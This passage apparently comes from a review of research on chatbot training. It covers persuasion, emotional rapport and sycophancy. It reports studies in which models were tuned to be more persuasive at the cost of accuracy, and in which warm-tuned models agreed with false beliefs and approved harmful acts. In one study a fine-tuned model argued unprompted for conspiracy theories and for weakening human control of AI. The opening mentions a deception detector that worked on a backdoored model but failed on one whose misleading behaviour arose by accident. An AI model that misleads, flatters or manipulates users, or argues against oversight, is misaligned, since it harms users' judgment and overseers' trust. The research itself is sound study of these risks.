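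Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%, with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. It did little better than guessing on the model from the team's own programming experiment. They suggest that misleading behaviour that arises by accident may differ from the kind that researchers build in. Developers therefore can't count on tools made for deliberate deception to catch this problem, although the detector's failure doesn't show that the model lacks intentions.

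### Judging an answer and changing an opinion

All these experiments test whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones on questions with an answer key. Wen's evaluators had no stake in how a short story ended, apart from being paid for judging correctly. Someone who accepts a false claim about the story has been persuaded, but only about something they had no view on three minutes earlier.

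Changing opinions on contested matters, such as immigration or taxes, is different from convincing people that a wrong answer is right. People already have a view, often one they care about, and there may be no correct answer to check it against. Researchers therefore measure the persuasive effect, the change in people's opinions compared with a control group. A model could become better at defending wrong answers to reading questions without changing anyone's political opinions. It could also change opinions with accurate facts, although more persuasive political arguments are sometimes less accurate. Believable but invented statistics might help a model both defend wrong answers and change opinions, but Wen and colleagues did not test their models on opinions.

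## Does the training make chatbots better at changing opinions?

Suppose people rate their support for a rise in fuel duty at 58 out of 100 on average just after discussing it with a chatbot, while similar people who had no such discussion rate theirs at 50. The chatbot's persuasive effect is then 8 percentage points. Researchers need the second group because answers can shift between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

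In most experiments of this kind, the researchers tell the chatbot which side to argue, so the results show how well a model can persuade on request. That matters if a political campaign or a scammer is giving the instructions, but these experiments don't measure how much the same model sways someone who simply asks a factual question, such as what fuel duty is for.

### Choosing the reply most likely to change a mind

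Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (released as a preprint in July 2025 and later published in *Science*). Across three studies, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, covering 707 political issues in total. The researchers gave the model a position to defend and one of eight strategies, picked at random. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

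Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

To make models more persuasive, the team built a reward model that predicted opinion change, rather than the human ratings used in ordinary RLHF. They took 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation up to a given point. In later conversations, the chatbot generated at least 12 drafts at every turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection.

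For example, a participant might object that higher fuel duty would hurt people in villages without buses. One draft reply might express sympathy and repeat the case for cleaner air, while another might give figures for what rural drivers would pay and explain how the government could refund it. If the reward model predicts that the second draft will move the participant's opinion 4 points further than the first, the participant sees the second draft.

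The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They tested both methods on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B. Without either method, the models had an average persuasive effect of 7.3 points.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
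| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

The reward model made these models about a third more persuasive. According to the preprint, it raised the smaller one from roughly 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

Imitation may have failed because participants who are easy to persuade can change their opinions a lot whatever the chatbot writes. A model that imitates their conversations learns ordinary replies along with effective ones. The reward model compares replies to the same person at the same point in a conversation, so differences between people matter less.

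Using a reward model to choose among drafts did much less for models that companies had already trained extensively. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, it added an average of 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write similar drafts, so choosing among them makes less difference. The companies' training may also have already instilled some of what the reward model selects for.

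### Two versions of GPT-4o

The companies' own training also seems to affect persuasion. The team tested OpenAI's versions of GPT-4o from 6 August 2024 and 27 March 2025. The older version had a persuasive effect of 8.62 points and the newer one 11.76. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.50 points, slightly more than the difference between those two averages. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower.

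This is a large difference for two models with the same name. Across all the models tested, a tenfold increase in the computation used for initial training was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion. If that trend held, using a hundred times as much computation as the largest models of the time would add only 3.19 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training because they believe the two versions are equal in scale. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between them. Ordinary preference training is a serious candidate, because the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between answers. The newer version came out a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. But OpenAI may also have changed the example responses or the rewards for particular tasks, and either could affect how many facts the model offers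 and how it argues.

### More claims, whether or not they are true

The eight strategies came from research on human persuasion. They included storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a canvasser draws out the other person's experiences before making a case. None worked as well as telling the model to supply facts and evidence. That instruction had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain request.

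The researchers then measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation is very uncertain because there were only eight strategies, and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in the three studies, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among the company-trained models.

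The reward model raised the two Llama models' output by only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that increase would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, so the reward model was probably also selecting better claims or better ways of presenting them.

When chatbots made more claims, a smaller share of them was usually accurate. With instructions to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The model therefore made roughly twice as many true claims, and more than four times as many false ones, when instructed to use information.

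Chatbots don't seem to persuade people by making false claims. In one test, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The test is weak because the increase was so small, but across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They used a language model with web search to rate accuracy, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

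Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. The team tried giving models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, fine-tuning on personal details such as age and political party, and letting the reward model use the same information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. The information came from a short survey, so the result may not hold for a chatbot with months of a user's conversations in its memory.

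The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who began by disagreeing. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average condition in the experiments produced about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

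*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports a later set of experiments that compared newer models with people who persuade professionally or competitively, using 18,978 text conversations. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On political topics, they were told to use the information strategy from the earlier work. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

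The human persuaders had an incentive to do well, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten political positions for the contest and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
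| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

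The coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. An ordinary AI reply averaged 294 words and started to appear in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With similar lengths and delays, the AI's lead fell to 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7, and it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned dropped by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how well it had understood them.

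This supports the earlier finding about information density, and is stronger evidence because the researchers directly changed the amount of text. But they cut length and speed together, so we can't tell from the tie which mattered more. A fast reply may also leave people less time to think of objections.

The researchers checked whether emphatic language could explain the AI's advantage instead. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders but also hedged less, and allowing for these differences did not reduce its advantage. A confident manner may make a hurried rater more likely to accept a wrong answer without making a political argument much more persuasive.

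Participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, people gave an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 7 pence after talking to a professional canvasser. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

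The newer models' higher scores are not a measure of progress since 2025. The AI's average effect on political opinions was 13.9 points in the first two experiments, but the debaters had picked issues they expected to argue well, and the control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The experiments also compare finished models with people, so they show how persuasive the models are but not which part of their training made them persuasive.

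### What ordinary preference training could contribute

Hackenburg's first reward model shows that the methods used in RLHF can make a chatbot more persuasive when replies are scored for persuasiveness. But an ordinary rater who asks for an explanation of fuel duty may well give a lower score to a reply that argues for one side, even if it is convincing.

Still, some of what raters reward could help a model persuade. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and the reward model behind Claude 2 gave much higher scores to answers that offered reasons. A model trained to give longer answers with more reasons would probably put more claims into a political argument. Training on ratings also makes models better at following instructions, which a model needs to do when it is told to argue for a position using facts.

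This argument combines separate findings, and it could fail at several points. A longer answer doesn't necessarily contain more claims, because the extra words could be description. Supervised fine-tuning alone may teach enough instruction-following. Much of the AI's advantage over the debaters may come from speed, which preference training does not provide.

A direct test would give the same model identical instructions before and after preference training and measure how far each version moved people's opinions. One pair among the 19 models comes close. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned the raw predictor Qwen1.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on generic conversations, and also included Alibaba's own chat version of the model. In the main article they use both to study the effect of scale and don't compare them with each other. Such a comparison would reflect all of Alibaba's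 post-training, not just its preference training. A cleaner test would use an open model whose developers published the versions saved immediately before and after preference training.

### Training on an audience's choices

Another experiment is closer in form to RLHF, because its training data were choices between pairs of messages. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions from the same source, such as a real product description. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who picked the version they preferred.

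The researchers used two training methods. In the simpler one, they fine-tuned the model on the version the majority chose and discarded the other. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the characters' written comments. The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on new material, and used a separate model, GPT-4o, to look for false or misleading statements.

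| Task and model, with text feedback | Wins against the original | Share of messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

After training, the models won slightly more often and, in five of the six cases, made more false or misleading claims, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. In one social media post about a bombing, the trained model raised the death toll from the reported 78 to 80. Election statements also became more populist, casting opponents as a threat to the constitution.

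The percentages in the paper's abstract sound more dramatic, partly because they are relative increases in rare events. The abstract also pairs some results from different training runs. For instance, it reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the training method that increased sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

El and Zou repeated the work with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Training again increased wins, along with populism and misleading sales claims. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly, so the side effects depend a good deal on the audience.

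The researchers also checked one result with people. Shown two descriptions of a product, people said they would be more likely to buy from the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This is close to the model's success rate with the simulated audience, but it covers only one model and one task. The researchers did not measure opinions before and after, and choosing the better of two sales pitches is quite different from changing one's mind. They add that real users could use outside knowledge to penalise invented details, which might reduce the harm.

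The audience's role also limits what the experiment can show about RLHF. These characters chose as customers, voters and social media users, so a message won by appealing to them. Hired raters are told to consider accuracy and helpfulness too. The results are therefore a better guide to what might happen if an advertiser trained a model on sales than to the effect of training on ordinary raters' judgments.

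### Persuasion without instructions

The models in these experiments were all asked to argue for a policy or a product. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would start arguing for a claim without being asked. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been through post-training. They gave it a claim, such as that cats are better than dogs, and instructed it to respond to a person's view of that claim. A simulated user then expressed disbelief. Another language model judged whether the chat model tried to persuade the user in its first reply.

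The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 arguments for harmless positions, leaving out any that used deception. Afterwards it argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23%, and for claims that would weaken human control of AI in 33%, up from 25%. For plainly harmful claims, such as advice to kidnap someone, the rate rose from zero to 4%. The effect of training on benign persuasion therefore spread to topics the training data did not cover.

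The team also tried to change the model's character without retraining it, by adding a pattern associated with a trait, such as sycophancy, to its internal activity. The altered model showed the trait but did not reliably argue for the claims more often. This is not very surprising for sycophancy, because the simulated user always began by doubting the claim, and a model that agreed with the user would have had no reason to defend it.

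These results provide little direct evidence about RLHF, because the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate persuasive arguments, and they tested only one model on one such dataset. The count of persuasion attempts also includes replies that most people would want, such as those defending true and harmless facts against a doubtful user, which the model did 91% of the time before any extra training. On controversial topics, the judge found attempts at persuasion in 78% of the untuned model's replies. Chang and colleagues describe that model as typically balanced, so the judge may have counted fairly mild advocacy. They did not check the judge's verdicts against people's, and they measured attempts to persuade, not changes of opinion.

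In ordinary use, a chatbot may also strengthen the opinions people already hold, an effect these experiments would miss. Hackenburg's teams assigned the model a position and measured how far people's opinions moved towards it. A chatbot trained to please has no assigned position in ordinary use and is more likely to support whatever the user already thinks. If it agreed both with users who favour higher fuel duty and with users who oppose it, each group could become more certain while the average opinion stayed the same.

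## How does the training produce rapport and an illusion of emotional connection?

Agreeing with people is one way to make them feel understood, and a chatbot has several others. Suppose a woman called Priya writes that her best friend moved to Leeds last month, that she has barely heard from her since, and that she feels daft for minding so much. A chatbot could answer:

"You could send her a short message suggesting a regular time to talk, perhaps Sunday evening. Moving takes up a lot of time, so a slow reply may not mean much. You could also make one plan with someone nearby this week."

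It could also put the same advice like this:

"Oh Priya, that sounds really lonely, and it isn't daft to mind. I'd miss her too. Moving takes up a lot of time, so a slow reply may not mean much. Why not suggest a regular call on Sunday evenings, after choir? You could also make one plan with someone nearby this week. What do you miss most about having her around?"

The second answer contains six behaviours that can create rapport, and someone comparing the two answers might prefer it for any of them.

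| Behaviour | In the answer to Priya | Why someone might prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | "it isn't daft to mind" | It eases her worry that she is overreacting |
| Mirroring of mood | "that sounds really lonely" | The reply fits how she feels as well as what she asked |
| Personal address | "Oh Priya" | The advice looks as if it is meant for her alone |
| First-person talk of feeling | "I'd miss her too" | She seems to have company in her sadness |
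| Remembered detail | "after choir" | She doesn't have to explain her week again |
| Follow-up question | "What do you miss most…?" | She can keep talking, and the chatbot seems interested |

A hired rater would probably value some of these less than Priya does. If she mentioned her choir in an earlier conversation, the rater may never have seen it, and won't be answering the question at the end. Users don't always reward questions either. Meta's chatbot asked about half as many questions after training on hearts.

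### What the word "illusion" claims

A person can feel rapport with a chatbot while thinking of it as software. An illusion of emotional connection is the further impression that the chatbot cares about the user in return. "I'd miss her too" invites that impression because it implies that the chatbot has feelings and shares Priya's.

The sentence doesn't establish either of these things. If people tend to choose answers that contain such sentences, preference training makes them more common, whether or not any feeling lies behind them. Calling the bond an illusion is therefore a claim about the evidence for it. Whether AI systems have feelings is an open question. Even if a system had them, a sentence that training favoured for its appeal would be poor evidence of what they were or whether they concerned Priya. Her own feelings are real, and so is any comfort she gets from the reply.

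### How chatbots behave over several turns

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured how common 14 human-like behaviours are in four chatbots: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The behaviours range from using the word "I" to expressing empathy and claiming to have a body. A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each chatbot. Three other models checked the chatbots' messages for most of the behaviours, and the researchers counted a behaviour when at least two of the three found it.

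The four chatbots behaved similarly. Their most frequent kind of behaviour was building a relationship with the user, for example through empathy or validation. Validation and first-person pronouns each appeared in more than half of every chatbot's messages. Human-like behaviours were most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. In a sample exchange, the simulated user asks how the chatbot deals with uncomfortable situations, and it replies that it takes deep breaths and steps outside for a few minutes when things get overwhelming.

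The researchers wrote the opening messages to draw out this kind of answer, so the behaviours may be rarer in ordinary use. They also report that, for most of the behaviours, more than half of first appearances came after the opening turn, which they take as a reason to test whole conversations. This doesn't show that the behaviours build up, because a rare behaviour equally likely in each of five turns would first appear after the opening turn about 80% of the time. The behaviours were also more likely in a turn that followed one containing any of them, which is better evidence of a build-up, although some conversations may have been on more personal subjects throughout.

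The behaviours also affect how people see a chatbot. In an experiment, 1,101 people talked to either a highly human-like system or a minimally human-like one, and their impressions agreed with the automated counts of these behaviours.

### Mirroring on companion apps

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, looked for mirroring in real conversations. They collected screenshots that people posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai, and extracted more than 30,000 short dialogues of about five turns each. A program then scored every turn from 0 to 1 on each of eight emotions, including joy, sadness and anger.

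The emotions in the chatbots' replies partly followed those in the users' messages. When a user's message scored 0.10 higher for joy, the reply scored about 0.03 higher on average. For anger, the reply scored 0.01 higher. Overall, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than the users did, and less anger and disgust. For seven of the eight emotions, users were the first to express the emotion strongly.

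Some of the statistics are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers report an average similarity of 0.46 between the emotions in a user's message and in the reply, and show that this is well above zero. But emotion scores can't be negative, so neither can the similarity, and almost any set of conversations would average above zero. Their comparison with random pairs is more informative. Over the course of a dialogue, the emotions in the user's and the chatbot's messages matched more closely when both sides came from the same dialogue than when they came from different ones. Even this partly reflects a shared subject, because a user and a chatbot discussing a funeral will both use sad words.

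Mirroring also extended to abuse. When users introduced extreme sexual or violent content, the chatbots played along about 60 to 70% of the time and rarely refused. These percentages are rough, because the model that classified the replies agreed with human annotators on only 61% of a sample. People also tend to post screenshots of strange or shocking exchanges, so the dialogues show what companion chatbots could do at the time but are a poor guide to how often they did it.

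### What warmth does to accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with more empathy, validation and informal language, while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained five models to be warmer, using supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten responses. The models ranged in size from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o.

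The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' across four tests, which covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

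The researchers checked several other explanations for the loss of accuracy. When they fine-tuned three of the models on cold, neutral versions of the same responses, accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the loss. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but allowing for length hardly changed the result. Apart from the smallest model, which did worse on one test, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the loss of accuracy.

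Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate warmth with softening the truth from human writing, in which people often do this to stay on good terms. In the paper's example, a user writes that they are feeling down and that they think the Earth is flat, and the warm reply offers sympathy, then agrees that the Earth is flat. Priya's feeling deserved validation, but a model can also validate a belief that doesn't deserve it.

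The researchers note that their tests may overstate the risk, because the test questions had clear right answers and few real messages combine a personal disclosure with a factual question. Commercial developers may also train their models more carefully than the researchers did, they add.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability or dependence in users, without anyone reading the text. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud, and compared its heaviest users with a random sample of voice users.

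Most of the sampled conversations were neutral or practical. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, and signs of emotion were generally more common among the heaviest users. In a survey with 4,076 responses, the heaviest users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. People chose whether to answer the survey, so it may not represent either group well.

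The project also included a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot most showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so heavy use may reduce contact with other people, or people with less company may turn to a chatbot more. Participants who were lonelier at the start also tended to have worse outcomes.

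The first analysis of the trial linked voice to better emotional well-being, but only after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. This result is fragile because the version people received may have affected how long they talked, so adjusting for time loses some of the protection that random assignment provides. The finding also predates an October 2025 revision of the trial's analysis.

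### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a chatbot's manner causes attachment by varying the manner of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, and leaving the rest alone. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with "relationship-seeking" replies, which express feelings, share supposed experiences and show interest in the user. Adding the pattern made the model warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. By adding or subtracting different amounts, they produced five versions, with the ordinary model in the middle.

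In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot that could or could not remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones in the main trial, on scales from 0 to 100.

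| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Found it likeable | +5.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relied on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Saw the chatbot as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

The colder versions were colder than an ordinary chatbot, so these differences are larger than the effect of making an ordinary one warmer. Appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth and were lower for the most effusive version.

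The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded with use. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People also felt less understood as the month went on. Sadness at the end of conversations increased for every version, and faster for the warmer ones, but most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

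Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. By their classification, 23% of participants showed it. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. This estimate comes from a one-sided test, which makes it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. The pattern is also only a warning sign of dependence and is not enough to diagnose it. On a behavioural measure at the end of the study, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but the share did not differ significantly between the warmer and colder versions.

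The month of warmer conversation had no detectable effect on well-being. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, and 0.04 on a measure of loneliness and social contact. The margins of error rule out all but small average effects in either direction. People assigned emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so the researchers suspect that they missed a benefit rather than being harmed. That comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

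Participants noticed when the chatbot could recall earlier conversations, but on most measures this made no difference to their attachment. People found the relationship-seeking versions more personalised even when their chatbot had no memory. In Priya's case, "I'd miss her too" may therefore contribute more to the apparent bond than the mention of choir.

### Comfort from a known machine

One could reply that people know what they are talking to and are entitled to enjoy it, and much of the evidence supports this. On average, participants in Kirk's trial still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, and most still believed that AI is not truly conscious. They also felt more positive after talking to the warmer versions than after talking to the colder ones.

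Practical use and comfort also overlap. In the same trial's opening survey, a third of participants had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many people use companion apps in moderation. *Supportive?*, an MIT Media Lab article, describes a survey of 404 regular users in which only 15% logged on every day and more than 90% usually stayed for under an hour. A few people may benefit greatly. Chu and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 3% of Replika users credited the chatbot with easing suicidal thoughts, though the survey could not show what would have happened without the chatbot.

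The reply's claim that people know what they are talking to is weaker, because using a chatbot can change what they believe about it. After a month with the relationship-seeking versions, participants rated AI 11 points higher for seeming conscious. Their belief that it really is conscious was also about 5 points stronger, an increase that did not appear after a single conversation. During that month, they read sentences that the researchers had made warmer by adjusting a number, and learned nothing new about how the system works.

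In a general sample of adults, a month of short conversations with a warm chatbot seems neither to harm nor to improve mental health. But such a trial can't rule out serious effects, good or bad, in a small number of people who are isolated or unwell, or in those who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

### How much of this comes from preference training?

Chu and colleagues call emotional entanglement an inevitable by-product of models tuned to human preferences. Their study didn't test this claim, which may not be true of some of the apps it covered. Chai's 2023 chatbot, for instance, used predictions of engagement only to choose among its drafts.

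Rapport has several other possible sources. A raw text predictor can produce "I'd miss her too" because it was trained on many letters and forum posts in which people comfort each other. Supervised fine-tuning can make a model habitually warm, as the experiment with rewritten responses showed. In the same study, instructions to be warm in the system prompt sometimes had similar effects, though smaller and less consistent ones. Companies also deliberately train for personality. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", Anthropic builds models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users, and Replika and Character.AI design theirs for friendship and romance. Kirk and colleagues changed the manner of a finished model without training it on anyone's preferences.

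Their trial does help with one step of the argument, whether people would choose the warmer reply. They probably would in a first conversation, if asked which reply they liked. But participants did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, so raters who judge only helpfulness might show little preference. The reward gap for warmth may therefore depend on the instructions a developer gives its raters, and it could be larger for thumbs-up clicks, which come with no instructions.

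Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually collect preferences over single interactions, when a relationship-seeking manner is most appealing. A reward model trained on these first impressions would reflect the 11-point lead but not its later drop to 4. People like moderate warmth best, which should limit how warm this training makes a chatbot, provided the training data include enough effusive replies to show that people dislike them.

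Newer models seem to be warmer. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rose by about one point a year, and the typical 2025 model fell between the ordinary Llama and the moderately warm version that people found most appealing. Preference training could explain this rise, but so could companies deciding to give their chatbots friendlier personalities.

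Researchers have studied how preference training affects agreement with false beliefs by comparing versions of the same model from before and after that training, and the results differ between model families. None of the studies of rapport described here makes that comparison. It could be made, because Ibrahim's team has published its test of human-like behaviours and some open models come with versions saved between training stages. Running the same five-turn conversations with each version would show whether replies like "I'd miss her too" first become common when the model imitates example responses or when it trains on people's choices.

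## Does a chatbot that people like have more influence over them?

Suppose Priya keeps using the warmer chatbot and grows fond of it. It then tells her that her friend in Leeds has been selfish and that Priya should stop writing to her. She might take this more seriously than the same words from a program she had never used. Many warnings about likeable chatbots assume that she would. The reasoning is that people like and trust a chatbot whose manner they prefer. Because they trust it, they check its answers less carefully, which gives each conversation more influence, and they come back more often.

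Long before chatbots, psychologists had reasons to expect that people would be more influenced by those they like. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) reviews the main theories. Robert Cialdini's well-known list of ways to influence people includes liking, along with authority and scarcity. The elaboration likelihood model describes two routes to persuasion. People who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely more on surface cues, such as an attractive speaker or the number of arguments. Opinions based on surface cues change more easily later.

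These theories also suggest where the argument could fail. If liking works mainly as a surface cue, it should have little effect on someone who cares about the subject and thinks hard about it. People also know something about persuasion techniques and may resist those they notice, and flattery is fairly easy to spot.

### Agreement, trust and conviction

The best evidence for the early steps concerns agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 language models approved of things users had done or were considering. The models approved 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts where other users had judged the writer to be wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They also approved of 47% of harmful acts, such as copying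 a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase, because it matches the average of the figures for the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47). The rates for general advice and harmful acts leave out replies that didn't explicitly take a side. The typical model explicitly took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 general advice questions, so its approval rate there covers less than a third of its replies.

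The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts where most people would blame them, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

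| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying the style | Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply as high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trusted the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

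Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This difference makes it less likely that the chatbot only changed how people filled in a rating scale.

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, the closest of the three settings to ordinary use. The conflicts in the live experiment were also fairly mild. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title that they asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts partly so that participants' views could change and partly to spare them distress.

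The main limitation is that no one received a neutral reply. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared approving replies with disapproving ones. Some of the difference may therefore exist because the disapproving chatbots made people less sure of themselves. If so, chatbots that people trusted less also influenced them, but in the opposite direction.

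### More trust without more influence

The approving replies raised both trust and conviction, but this doesn't show that the trust caused the conviction. Being told you are right could raise each independently. Two other parts of the same experiments help to distinguish between these two explanations.

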